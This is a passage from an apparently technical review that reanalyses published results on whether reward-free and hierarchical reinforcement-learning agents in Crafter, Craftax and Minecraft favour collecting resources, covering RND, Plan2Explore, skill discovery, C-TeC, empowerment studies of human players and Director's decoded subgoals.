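The reward-free scores of about 2%, against 1.6% for random play, were far below DreamerV2's 10.0% with the task reward and the human experts' 50.5%. The success rates that matter most for collecting are these:

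| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 (task reward) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Collect Drink | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Collect Sapling | 50.2% | 34.1% | 25.5% | 86.6% | 67% |
| Collect Stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Place Plant | 44.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Place Table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
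| Make Wood Pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Wake Up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 73% |

Hafner writes that the reward-free agents occasionally collected coal, placed furnaces and made stone swords. In his full table, RND and Plan2Explore agents each collected coal in 0.1% of episodes. RND agents placed furnaces in 0.1% of episodes and Plan2Explore agents in 0.0%. Both made stone swords in 0.0%, which after rounding means fewer than one episode in 2,000. The calculations below use the table.

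Without any task reward, the agents cut wood about twice as often as the random agent and drank about five times as often. But they collected fewer saplings, which a general attraction to materials doesn't easily explain. It's also doubtful that they drank to survive, since RND's agents ate a cow in only 0.9% of episodes and rarely woke from sleep, and there was little penalty for dying. They may have drunk often simply because lakes stay in place and drinking requires no tools.

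The Wake Up row has the largest differences. Sleeping is one of the 17 actions, so a random agent will soon choose it. A sleeping agent presumably sees little new, which would explain why RND's agents avoided sleeping. They may also have died too early in many episodes to complete a night's sleep.

An agent's 22 success rates add up to the average number of different achievements it unlocks per episode. This average was 2.3 for the random agent, 1.9 for RND, 2.1 for Plan2Explore, 7.8 for DreamerV2 and 13.9 for the human experts. RND and Plan2Explore unlocked slightly fewer achievements per episode than the random agent, but their scores were higher because the logarithm in the score gives extra weight to gains on rare achievements, such as wooden tools.

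If we count only the six materials and leave out drinking, the random agent collected an average of 0.75 different materials per episode, RND 0.84 and Plan2Explore 0.73, compared with 2.4 for DreamerV2 and 4.2 for the experts. By this measure, training on novelty or uncertainty hardly changed how many kinds of material an agent gathered.

### Recounting the table

The collection shares below are this reference's own arithmetic, based on Hafner's published success rates. He didn't calculate such shares, and readers should recheck these before relying on them. The first column of figures is the achievement-list baseline, counted the same way.

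| Way of counting | List | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 achievements, drinking as collecting | 32% | 37% | 72% | 59% | 40% | 37% |
| Without Wake Up | 33% | 63% | 75% | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| Without Wake Up, drinking as survival but still in the total | 29% | 56% | 46% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Without Wake Up or drinking | 30% | 60% | 65% | 66% | 39% | 34% |

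In the first row, both reward-free agents are well above all four baselines. Taken at face value, this would be good evidence that agents trained without a task tend to collect.

But much of the difference comes from sleep. Wake Up accounts for 41% of the random agent's total, 23% of Plan2Explore's and 4% of RND's. An agent that sleeps less has a smaller total, so its collection share rises even if it gathers the same amount. Leaving out Wake Up raises the random agent's share from 37% to 63% and shrinks the gap between it and RND from 35 percentage points to about 12.

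Much of the remaining gap comes from drinking. In the second row, drinking accounts for 38% of RND's collecting and 40% of Plan2Explore's, but only 11% of the random agent's. Counting drinking as survival therefore lowers the reward-free agents' collecting shares much further, to 46%, compared with 56% for the random agent. This reverses the order, so the reward-free agents appear to collect less than the random agent.

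However, this reversal depends on the third row leaving waking out of the total but keeping drinking, which is questionable because both help the agent survive. A high rate of drinking then lowers the collection share, just as a high rate of sleeping did in the first row. If we leave both out, the reward-free agents again have the higher collection shares, at 65% and 66% against 60%. Leaving out eating as well makes almost no difference.

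The last row seems the fairest, since it compares collecting with making, placing, fighting and eating, and is not affected by sleep or drinking. A gap of five or six points is weak evidence, though, and the table of success rates has no error margins for individual achievements, so we can't tell how much the shares would vary between seeds. The gap between the reward-free agents and the more capable players is much larger, at about 26 points for DreamerV2 and 31 for the experts, but it has a simpler explanation than a tendency to collect.

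### Why unskilled agents mostly collect

In Crafter, an agent that makes little progress will tend to have a high collection share, because the tech tree starts with collecting. Suppose an agent tries to unlock the ten achievements on the way to a diamond in this order: wood, table, wood pickaxe, stone, coal, furnace, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe and diamond. At each stage it succeeds with the same probability $p$, and if it fails, the episode is over. It has no preference for collecting, because $p$ is the same for every kind of achievement. Its collection share is

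$$\text{share}(p) = \frac{p + p^4 + p^5 + p^8 + p^{10}}{p + p^2 + \dots + p^{10}}.$$

The share is 50% for $p = 1$, as for the perfectly efficient diamond seeker in the first section. It rises to 60% for $p = 0.5$, 72% for $p = 0.3$ and 90% for $p = 0.1$. A less capable agent rarely gets as far as using the wood it cuts, so cutting wood makes up more of its achievements.

The same ten achievements in Hafner's data follow this pattern. Collecting makes up 84% of the random agent's total on this route, 72% of RND's, 71% of Plan2Explore's, 50% of DreamerV2's and 51% of the human experts'. The reward-free agents fall between the random agent and the trained one, as we would expect from how far they got. Their lower collection share than the random agent's on this route suggests that their small lead in the last row of the table depends on achievements elsewhere in the tree.

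Those are mostly the two sapling achievements, collecting a sapling and planting it. An agent can't plant a sapling before collecting one, so dividing the success rate for planting by the rate for collecting gives roughly how often an agent that had collected a sapling also planted one. The random agent did so in about 89% of such episodes, RND in 63% and Plan2Explore in 55%. The random agent's rate is high because it keeps trying every action, including "Place Plant". The lower rates for RND and Plan2Explore aren't good evidence of a habit of keeping things, because the human experts, who knew what saplings were for, planted one in only 36% of the games in which they had collected one.

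The result for wood is the opposite, since the reward-free agents were more likely than the random agent to use the wood they collected. The random agent placed a table in about 18% of the episodes in which it collected wood, RND in 34% and Plan2Explore in 35%. DreamerV2, which was rewarded for placing a table, did so in 92%.

Success rates don't measure how much of a material an agent holds, so the expectation that a novelty bonus at first favours larger stocks is still untested. The benchmark is also a poor test of what happens later, when the novelty of a material should have worn off, because the agents had hardly begun to collect stone after a million steps and the published success rates are averaged over all of training.

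### Skills as places in Minecraft

RND and Plan2Explore each learn one exploring policy, so their results are weak evidence about objectives that reward an agent for having distinguishable skills. Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto (2021) tested such an objective in *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft*. Like DIAYN's, it is based on mutual information, but they fixed what each skill should aim for before training any policy.

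The experiment had three stages, following an earlier framework called Explore, Discover and Learn. In the first, an agent wandered at random around a limited area and recorded what it saw. The researchers chose random movement because they considered uniform exploration of complex three-dimensional worlds an unsolved problem.

In the second stage, Nieto and colleagues compared two ways of using a neural network to sort the recorded images into ten categories. One network was trained to compress each image to the nearest of ten learned codes and reconstruct the image from that code. The other was trained to represent images from nearby moments in similar ways, and a clustering algorithm then grouped the representations.

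In the third stage, each category became a skill. The agent received a reward of 1 at each step when its view belonged to the chosen category and 0 otherwise. The best policy was therefore to go where such views were common and stay there. Nieto and colleagues call the categories "navigation goals".

The first map was a flat area divided into nine regions that differed only in the type of floor. A random agent could easily cover all of it. With the second way of sorting images, six of the ten skills worked, and the other four had categories too scattered to guide the agent to a particular place. In one successful example, the agent started receiving the reward after about ten steps and then received it about 80% of the time.

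The method failed on a more realistic map when it used images alone. One category spread over most of the map, so the agent was rewarded in too many places to have a clear destination. Nieto and colleagues solved this by adding the agent's coordinates relative to its starting point, so that the network could separate two identical-looking mountains. Based on the agent's paths in ten trials per skill, they judged that at least six of the ten resulting skills seemed usable as building blocks for a higher-level policy, but they did not test the skills on a further task.

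All of these skills involved reaching places rather than gathering things. This is only weak evidence against the idea that skill discovery leads to collecting, because the experiment was very unlikely to produce gathering skills. The network sorted only views and positions, so gathering could form a category only if it changed what the agent saw. The categories also came from random wandering, which rarely gets far with gathering in Minecraft. The title of a related paper by the same three researchers, *Discovery and Learning of Minecraft Navigation Goals from Pixels and Coordinates*, accurately describes the skills as navigation goals.

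In their general explanation of intrinsic motivation, Nieto and colleagues write that agents without external rewards aim "to gain resources and influence on what can be done in the environment". The skills in their experiment gave the agent some control over where it went, but the results provide no evidence about whether it gained resources.

### Skills from the inventory in Craftax

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes almost the opposite design. It trains skills in Craftax-Classic without task reward, and the network that represents the agent's situation receives only 12 inventory features. These are presumably the counts of Crafter's six materials and six tools, since the game has 12 item types. If an objective based on distinguishable outcomes leads mainly to collecting whenever its input includes the inventory, it should do so here.

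Each episode has two phases. In the first, all skills share the same behaviour, which is meant to bring the agent to a state from which it can do many different things. In the second, each skill continues separately. In an example episode, the agent collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword during the shared phase. Separate skills then led to sleeping and waking, making a pickaxe, planting a sapling, collecting stone, building a furnace and defeating an enemy.

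Only one of these six outcomes is collecting. Six independent draws from Crafter's achievement list would include at most one collecting achievement about 38% of the time, so the example is consistent with no tendency toward or away from collecting. It also comes from a single training run and may not be representative.

The number of collection skills in this example depends on how the skills are labeled. Labeling each one by its final result gives one collection skill. But at least three others also required collecting, since the agent needed wood for the pickaxe, a sapling for the planting and stone for the furnace. Counting every skill that involves gathering could therefore give four. All the skills also benefited from wood the agent had gathered before the skills separated.

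Sleeping and fighting are harder to explain, because neither directly changes the 12 features. The agent may have slept and fought while pursuing some other difference in its inventory, or while leaving its inventory unchanged. A skill that leaves the inventory unchanged could help tell skills apart, like DIAYN's skill of holding no wood.

The Minecraft and Craftax experiments suggest that what the designer lets the method observe strongly affects the kind of skill it finds. Views and coordinates led to skills for reaching places, while inventory features led to a mix that included making, placing and collecting. This mix fits the earlier expectation that a bias towards possessions would also favour tools.

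No paper that has tested a diversity-driven method in Crafter, Craftax or Minecraft since 2021 appears to have reported all the method's skills by type. The example from *Scaling Empowered Agents* comes closest. Much of the field, including Xiao and colleagues, works with mazes and simulated robots, where there is nothing to collect.

### Newer rewards for exploration

More has happened in reward-free exploration, where the aim is a single policy that discovers as much as possible. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, proposed a method called C-TeC, which rewards the agent for being in situations whose future is hard to predict. It trains one network to represent the current state and action, and another to represent states that come later. Training brings the two representations together when one really did follow the other and pushes them apart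 otherwise. The reward is the distance that remains:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_f}\big[\lVert \phi(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_f) \rVert\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a later state from the same episode. If the representations were perfect, this would be equivalent to maximising

$$\mathcal{H}[S_f \mid s_t,a_t] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big].$$

The first term is large when many different things could happen next, and the second is larger when what happens next is common in the agent's past experience.

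The second term penalises rare inventories. A state that makes up 10% of past experience contributes $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and one that makes up 0.01% contributes $\ln 0.0001 \approx -9.2$. A simple novelty bonus would reward rare states instead. In practice, the networks' errors add some reward for unfamiliar situations, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether C-TeC would favour large stocks.

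Mohamed and colleagues suggest that C-TeC does well in Crafter because it favours states that can lead to a larger set of possible futures. The first term may therefore favour having some materials, because an agent with wood and stone can do more things next. In Craftax-Classic, however, they sample later states with a discount factor of 0.3, so fewer than 3% of the sampled states are more than three steps ahead. The term could make it attractive to stand beside a table with some wood in hand, but it gives almost no reason to build up a reserve for later.

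Mohamed and colleagues trained C-TeC in Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, a thousand times as many as in the 2021 benchmark. Their agent also had a memory and received its inventory and surroundings as a list of numbers. It unlocked more achievements, measured by the sum of their success rates, than RND, two other exploration methods and a random agent. The comparison doesn't report the "Collect" achievements separately, so we can't calculate their share of the total.

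Mohamed and colleagues also compared C-TeC with ETD in Crafter. ETD is an earlier method that rewards the agent for reaching states many steps away from every state it has already visited in the episode. C-TeC clearly outperformed ETD, so rewarding distance was not the better strategy here. This is relevant to the earlier prediction for METRA, which also rewards distance. The comparison may have favoured C-TeC, though, because the team tried several configurations of C-TeC and kept the best, but used the published settings for ETD.

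A small example in their paper shows how the two rewards differ. An agent chooses between two branches, one where it moves ahead at every step and one where it gets stuck 90% of the time. The ETD agent chooses the slow branch, where states are far apart in time, and the C-TeC agent chooses the fast one. In a crafting game, a reward like ETD's should make slow-to-obtain materials such as iron more attractive relative to quick ones such as wood. The agent would then prefer difficult collecting, or making tools that take equally long to obtain, and a table of success rates for both methods could test this.

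C-TeC's reward also differs from RND's in that it doesn't fade to zero late in training. In a simplified mathematical analysis, Mohamed and colleagues found no stable behaviour that their agent could easily settle into, which would imply that its behaviour keeps changing. They call the assumptions very unrealistic, so the analysis is weak evidence about whether the agent would keep collecting.

Agents without task reward can now get past wood and water. The example episode in *Scaling Empowered Agents* included stone and a furnace, which the 2021 agents reached in well under 1% of episodes. If the newer agents usually progress further than the 2021 agents did, their collection shares should be lower than the roughly 65% of RND and Plan2Explore, for the same reason that DreamerV2's was. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

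### People and agents without a score

The human experts in the 2021 data knew the rules, so they are hard to compare with reward-free agents. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied more comparable players, who watched a short video about the controls but had no score and no stated objective. The researchers let 24 adults and 51 children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, and analysed the data from the 26 children who were at least eight years old and met their other conditions.

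Lidayan and colleagues made the game slightly easier than the original by lengthening the daylight hours and removing five of the most advanced actions, which didn't fit on a handheld controller. They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 random seeds. NovelD agents received a reward for moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations, APT agents received one for visiting a wide variety of states, and the third kind received the usual task reward.

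Adults did better than both reward-free agents on all five of the study's exploration measures, which cover achievements and how much of the map a player visits. The agent with the task reward did about as well as the adults on the average number of achievements per episode. Agents needed more than 100 times as much interaction with the game to reach a similar level. The 2021 conclusion that reward-free agents explore Crafter poorly therefore holds even when they are compared with people who have no instructions. However, many of the players had relevant experience, as 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

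Lidayan and colleagues then asked which of three quantities best tracks successful exploration. Entropy measures how varied a player's states are. Information gain measures how much a player learns from new combinations of state and action, with less credit for repetition. Empowerment, which the previous section described for a choice among skills, here concerns the choice of a single action. For one state $s$, they define it as

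$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s),$$

the largest possible mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$. They calculate this from the transitions each player actually experienced and add it up over all states.

Both entropy and empowerment rose with the achievements that adults and children unlocked, but information gain didn't. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety may be more useful early in exploration and a reward for control later.

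Acquiring resources increases a state's empowerment only until the player has enough for every available action, which limits the link that the empowerment result seems to show between successful play and acquiring resources. Suppose a player faces open ground with nothing to pick up. With an empty inventory, no crafting action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. With one stone and enough wood for a table, the player can place the stone, place the table or leave things as they are, and these three outcomes give an empowerment of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

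Summing empowerment over states gives some credit for stockpiling if the state description includes item counts, even though the empowerment of a single state gives none. Lidayan and colleagues describe each state by what the player is facing, what is in the inventory and any rise in health, food, water or energy. With counts included, facing a tree with one piece of wood and facing a tree with two are different states. At each count below the limit of nine, the player can choose whether to add another piece, and that choice is worth one bit. A player who collects wood up to the limit therefore gets up to nine bits from trees, while one who only ever takes a single piece gets at most two.

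The study's definition of a state also makes some correlation between achievements and both empowerment and entropy almost inevitable. Collecting, making and placing all change the inventory, so a player who unlocks more of these achievements encounters more states, and each can add to both measures. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations are sensitive to how they represent states. Repeating the analysis without the inventory would help show how much of the correlation comes from it.

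NovelD had about the same empowerment as the agent with the task reward, and more than the children. APT, which was supposed to seek variety, had lower entropy than the other learning agents. So a reward's name or stated purpose doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do with it. None of the three quantities or five exploration scores separates collecting from other achievements, so the study doesn't show what share of achievements was collecting, for either people or agents.

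Recordings of players talking to themselves give some idea of why people gather. Lidayan and colleagues quote goals such as wanting to "get the tree" and to "mine some stuff". One player planned to build a table with wood and then make a pickaxe, so at least that player wanted the wood for something specific. Children who expressed goals more often also unlocked more achievements, although this result is based on only ten children.

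The study recorded the complete state of the world at every step of human play, and Lidayan and colleagues have published a dataset from it. Researchers should be able to use the dataset to measure how many items people hold, how long they keep them and how often they collect more than they use. The same measurements would show whether a reward-free agent stockpiles, but they would require new recordings or access to the training runs.

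## Director: the subgoals a hierarchical agent sets in Crafter

Success rates measure only what an agent achieved. In a hierarchical agent, one part selects goals and another learns to reach them, so researchers can also look at the goals it used along the way. Hafner considered Crafter suitable for studying such agents because successful play naturally splits into sub-tasks. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later introduced Director, a hierarchical agent whose internal goals people can view as pictures. In Crafter, some of these pictures showed an inventory with more wood or stone in it. This may be the most direct evidence that an agent can come up with collecting goals by itself, but the part of Director that selects goals learned from Crafter's task reward, which makes the evidence much harder to interpret.

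### How Director chooses a goal

Director trains its four main parts at the same time: a world model, a goal autoencoder, a manager and a worker. The manager and the worker are both policies, and the manager sets goals for the worker.

The world model condenses what the agent has seen so far in an episode into a state $s_t$, a list of 1,024 numbers. One of its networks (repr) updates the state from the newest image $x_t$ and the last action, and another (dyn) predicts the next state without the image. A third (rec) reconstructs the image from the state, and a fourth (rew) predicts the task reward $r_t$. Together they minimise

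$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \Big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{repr}_\theta \,\|\, \mathrm{dyn}_\theta\big] + \lVert \mathrm{rec}_\theta(s_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + \big(\mathrm{rew}_\theta(s_{t+1}) - r_t\big)^2\Big).$$

The KL term is large when the state computed from the image differs from the predicted state, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The other terms penalise errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the manager and worker can train on 16-step sequences generated by the model.

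A goal in Director is another list of 1,024 numbers, describing a state for the agent to reach. Selecting so many numbers directly would be hard to learn. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on the same family of methods, likewise notes that good goals are difficult to find when any state of the world model can be one. Director's goal autoencoder therefore compresses each state into a code $z$ made up of eight variables with eight possible values each. This still allows $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, different codes. The autoencoder minimises

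$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lVert \mathrm{dec}_\phi(z) - s_t \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{enc}_\phi(z \mid s_t) \,\|\, p(z)\big],$$

where enc turns a state into a code and dec turns the code back into a state. The squared error makes the code informative, and the other term, with $p(z)$ uniform, encourages the encoder to use all the codes. The autoencoder trains on states from the agent's past experience, so the goals it can produce will mostly resemble situations the agent has already been in. Until the agent has held stone, for example, it is unlikely to have a code for an inventory with stone.

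The manager picks a new code every eight steps, or 1,250 times in a Crafter episode that lasts the full 10,000 steps. It learns from the task reward and from an exploration bonus,

$$r_t^{\text{expl}} = \lVert \mathrm{dec}_\phi(z) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad z \sim \mathrm{enc}_\phi(z \mid s_{t+1}).$$

This is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new state. Like other novelty bonuses, it tends to shrink as states become familiar. Hafner and colleagues divide the expected future total of each reward by its own running standard deviation and then combine the two:

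$$1.0 \cdot \frac{V^{\text{task}}}{\sigma^{\text{task}}} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{V^{\text{expl}}}{\sigma^{\text{expl}}}.$$

If one goal is one standard deviation better than another in task reward but one standard deviation worse in exploration bonus, it still scores higher by $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The exploration bonus can change the manager's choice only when the goals differ little in expected task reward or very much in novelty.

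The worker chooses the agent's actual actions. In the standard version of Director, it receives no task reward. Its reward depends only on how closely the agent's state matches the current goal $g$:

$$r_t^{\text{goal}} = \Big(\frac{g}{m}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{s_{t+1}}{m}\Big), \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert\big).$$

Hafner and colleagues call this the max-cosine reward. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. A state that points in the same direction as the goal earns 1 if it has the same length and 0.5 if it is half or twice as long. An ordinary cosine would give all three a reward of 1. A plain inner product would reward longer vectors more, which would encourage the worker to overshoot.

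When Hafner and colleagues tried other rewards, those based on inner products also worked well, but Euclidean distance did much worse. They suggest that inner products let a goal leave a feature of the state unspecified by setting it to zero. With max-cosine, the worker can ignore such a feature without losing reward unless the state vector is longer than the goal vector. In Crafter, a goal might therefore specify the inventory and leave the surrounding terrain mostly unspecified.

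### From the manager to the worker

Suppose the agent has two pieces of wood and stands a few steps from a tree. The world model computes the current state, the manager selects a code, and the autoencoder expands the code into 1,024 numbers. To inspect this subgoal, a researcher could feed the numbers to the world model's image decoder, which might show a similar meadow with a 4 beside the wood icon. The worker receives only the numbers, not the image.

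For illustration, assume that the worker earns 0.90 per step when the agent holds two pieces of wood, 0.95 with three and 1.00 with four. Standing still for eight steps would earn $8 \times 0.90 = 7.20$. If the agent instead walks for five steps, cuts one piece on the sixth and another on the seventh, and then waits, the worker earns

$$5 \times 0.90 + 0.95 + 2 \times 1.00 = 7.45.$$

If the worker cut a fifth piece on the last step, the inventory would differ from the goal again. If that step earned only 0.95, the total would fall to 7.40. The worker would therefore learn to reach a particular amount of wood and would gain nothing from a surplus. It would also lose reward if it used the wood for a table before the goal changed. Whether the agent builds up a stock depends on which goals the manager selects next.

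The example assumes that states with closer wood counts are more similar, which isn't guaranteed. Changing one digit may change the 1,024 numbers only a little, or a lot if the digit helps to predict the reward.

The manager selects a new goal every eight steps, whether or not the worker has reached the last one. It can select goals that take longer than eight steps to reach, and the worker can learn to pursue them because it estimates future reward as if the goal would stay the same. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could achieve.

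### What the goals in Crafter looked like

Hafner and colleagues decoded the manager's goals during episodes of play. In Crafter, some goals showed higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory display, as well as wooden tools. Others showed a cave, where the worker could find stone, coal and iron. As night fell and monsters were about to appear, the goals showed a small cave or an island where the agent could hide. The goals generally specified the agent's inventory more than its surroundings.

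This fits the earlier expectations that inventories would stand out in Crafter, because every world is new but the icons stay the same, and that a bias towards possessions would include tools. Hafner's (2022) Google Research blog post, also titled *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, mentions both resource collection and tools.

But the same agent, with the same settings, selected very different goals in other environments:

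| Environment | What earns the task reward | What the decoded goals showed |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Unlocking achievements | More wood and stone, wooden tools, caves, shelter at night |
| Pong | Scoring points against an opponent | A higher score in the display at the top of the screen |
| Visual Pin Pad | Stepping on coloured pads in the right order | The display of pads already activated, and particular pads |
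| DMLab Goals Small | Reaching an object in a 3D maze | The animation that plays after the agent collects the object |
| Walker | Walking forwards | A forward-leaning pose with the floor moving past |
| Ant Maze | Moving a four-legged robot to a target | Coloured walls along the route, then the target |

In each environment, the goals showed something that earns the task reward or helps the agent earn it. Pong is probably the closest parallel to Crafter, because its goals also showed a larger number in a display. In Pong, that number is the score, so the task reward is enough to explain the goal. In Crafter, cutting wood, mining stone and making wooden tools each earn a reward the first time the agent does them in an episode. A manager that only learned what earns reward would select goals much like those Hafner and colleagues describe.

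A second piece of wood doesn't earn another +1, but the agent needs several pieces for crafting. This may explain the higher counts, since a manager that accounts for future task reward would tend to select goals with more than one piece.

Programmers have built similar reserves into agents by hand. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes a Minecraft planner that works backwards from a diamond through the recipes to find the next thing the agent needs. Although the diamond is the only goal, the planner has the agent collect spare wood before going underground, and enough cobblestone for both a stone pickaxe and a furnace.

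If the agent kept setting goals with more wood long after it had enough for its remaining recipes, that would be better evidence of a tendency to accumulate. Hafner and colleagues don't report how high the counts went or how much of the material the agent used.

The goals of hiding at night also suggest that the task reward influences which goals Director sets. An agent that dies can't unlock any more achievements in that episode, and injuries slightly reduce its reward. An exploration bonus gives an agent much less reason to wait in a cave, where there is little new to see.

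### Reading goals from pictures

Even if we set aside the task reward, the published descriptions don't show what share of the subgoals involve collecting. They mention four materials (wood, stone, coal and iron), two wooden tools (a pickaxe and a sword), and two uses of terrain (finding materials and hiding). These are the kinds of goal the researchers noticed, and the descriptions don't include how often the manager selected each one. The paper illustrates Crafter with a single episode and doesn't explain how the team chose it.

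The pictures may also make inventory goals easier to notice. A person can immediately recognise a pickaxe icon or a change from 2 to 4, but may not be able to tell whether a slightly different arrangement of grass and trees is part of the goal. Not everything in a decoded picture guides behaviour, since in another maze task the worker reached the target objects even though the wall textures in the goal didn't match the maze's.

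Some parts of a goal may not appear in the picture. Hafner and colleagues point out that goals for a walking robot can include its speed, which a still image doesn't show. Crafter goals could similarly include the agent's memory of nearby terrain. Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability as a possible benefit of hierarchical agents, since people may find a sequence of meaningful skills easier to follow than individual actions. Director offers this benefit, but a viewer's label for a goal is still an interpretation.

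Hafner and colleagues suggest that later versions could use masks to let the manager specify only the parts of the state that currently matter. This might also make the goals easier to classify. If a mask left only the features that encode wood, the purpose of the goal would be much clearer.

### How the task reward reaches the worker

The task reward still influences what Director's worker learns, even though the worker does not receive it. In the blog post, Hafner writes that the worker "has no knowledge of the task", which is true of its reward function. The lack of task reward is an important difference from Feudal Networks, an earlier method in which both levels received task reward.

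Task reward most obviously influences the worker through the manager, which chooses the goals the worker practises on and tends to choose ones that lead to task reward. If these goals often show more wood, the worker will become good at getting wood. A wood-cutting skill learned this way shows that the worker can follow a goal, but it isn't evidence that an agent would have discovered the skill without task reward.

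The manager's goals also determine where the agent goes and what it holds, and the world model and goal autoencoder both train on that experience. Useful inventories therefore become more common in the training data, which should make them easier to represent as goals.

The task reward affects the world model more directly, because the world model is trained partly to predict reward. Training therefore pushes it to represent anything that helps predict the +1 for a new achievement, and the inventory helps a lot. The worker's reward compares states in this representation, so even the measure of similarity may give extra weight to changes that Crafter's designer chose to reward.

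The same difficulty affects any manager–worker agent whose manager learns from task reward. Removing task reward from the worker shows that the worker can learn without being directly rewarded for the task. To find out which goals an agent would choose on its own, researchers also have to remove task reward from the manager.

### Director's results in Crafter

Hafner and colleagues compared three agents in Crafter: the standard Director, a version whose worker also received task reward (weighted 0.5, against 1.0 for matching the goal), and DreamerV2, the non-hierarchical agent on which they built Director.

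The paper's appendix reports the Crafter results as learning curves over about four million steps, without final scores. Hafner and colleagues conclude that, across the standard benchmarks, Director matched DreamerV2 when the worker received task reward, while the standard version performed worse. Judging from the scales of the Crafter plots, the standard version's average return probably stayed below about 10 and the best agent reached about 12. A return of 10 means roughly ten achievements per episode, apart from small adjustments for health.

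*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) also notes that the version of Director competitive with Dreamer gave task reward to its low-level controller. So selecting subgoals didn't clearly make the agent better at Crafter, although the standard version learned a good deal from goals alone. Director's advantage was clearer on tasks with very rare rewards, such as the largest mazes, where it was the only tested agent that learned to reach the target.

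These results aren't directly comparable with DreamerV2's 10.0% score in the original Crafter benchmark, because the 2022 experiments ran longer and updated the networks only once every 16 steps. Updating less often saved time but made each step of experience slightly less useful.

In an appendix experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave the exploration bonus to the manager only, to the worker only, to both or to neither. The bonus was necessary in a large maze, but they concluded that agents didn't need it on the standard benchmarks, which included Crafter. Task reward was therefore enough for Director to learn in Crafter. The paper doesn't describe how removing the bonus affected the goals, but this result makes it less likely that the search for novelty produced the collecting goals.

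### The missing experiment

The most helpful experiment would reverse that one by setting the weight on the manager's task reward to zero and training the manager only on the exploration bonus. The world model would also have to stop learning from reward prediction, since otherwise the task reward could still shape the representation. Everything else could stay the same.

Researchers could then decode every goal and compare its inventory with the agent's inventory at that moment. A goal might show more of a material, a new tool, less of an item, or no change. Counting the goals in each category would show what share of the manager's goals involve collecting, and the difference in item counts would show whether the goals favour large stocks. It would be best to measure both at several points in training, since states become less novel as the agent revisits them.

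The count would also need a baseline, which could come from giving a trained worker goals decoded from random codes. Because the autoencoder's training encourages it to use all its codes, random ones should produce a wide variety of familiar states. If 30% of random goals and 32% of the manager's goals showed more materials, there would be little sign of a preference. A result of 30% against 70% would be much stronger evidence of one, especially if the manager's goals kept showing materials after those materials had stopped being new.

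Another test would keep the task reward except for the "Collect" achievements. The manager would still need materials to make and place things, so it should still select some collecting goals. The test would show how many of the original goals depended on the direct reward for collecting and how many came from the tech tree's material requirements.

The appendix doesn't include either experiment. Its tests remove the goal autoencoder or change the worker's reward, but all of them keep the manager's task reward. Nobody appears to have published either one since. They should be fairly easy to run, because the code is public and each original training run took less than a day on one GPU. Hafner and colleagues also say that finding out why Director works well is a promising direction for future research.

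### Hierarchical agents since Director

Some later agents build directly on Director, but there appear to be no published results for them in a crafting world. *DHP* (2025) uses a similar architecture but trains the agent with a reward based on whether it can reach a subgoal. *Multi-Resolution Skill Discovery for HRL Agents* (2025) considers goals at different distances from the agent, since nearby goals make movement more precise and distant ones make it smoother. Both changes could affect collecting. For example, a nearby goal might show one more piece of wood, and a distant one an iron pickaxe. Without results from Crafter, Craftax or Minecraft, we can't tell which goals these agents would choose.

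Crafter has also become less useful for showing that an agent needs a hierarchy. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports results after ten million steps for two sizes of DreamerV3, the non-hierarchical successor to DreamerV2. The smaller scored 34.9% with an average return of 14.0, and the larger scored 39.6% with an average return of 15.4. Both learned from task reward without selecting explicit subgoals.

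More recent hierarchical agents in crafting worlds often start with goals that people have specified. *HERAKLES* (2025) trains an agent in Crafter to combine low-level skills, but gives it 17 goals based on things to collect and make. Park and colleagues combined an instruction-following agent with either a language model or a hand-written planner. On difficult tasks such as making iron tools, agents without a planner almost never succeeded in 100 episodes per task. Agents with planners did better, and the hand-written planner did best on the iron pickaxe and iron sword. This is good evidence that dividing a task into subgoals can help, but we can learn little from the planners' subgoals about what an agent would choose without guidance.

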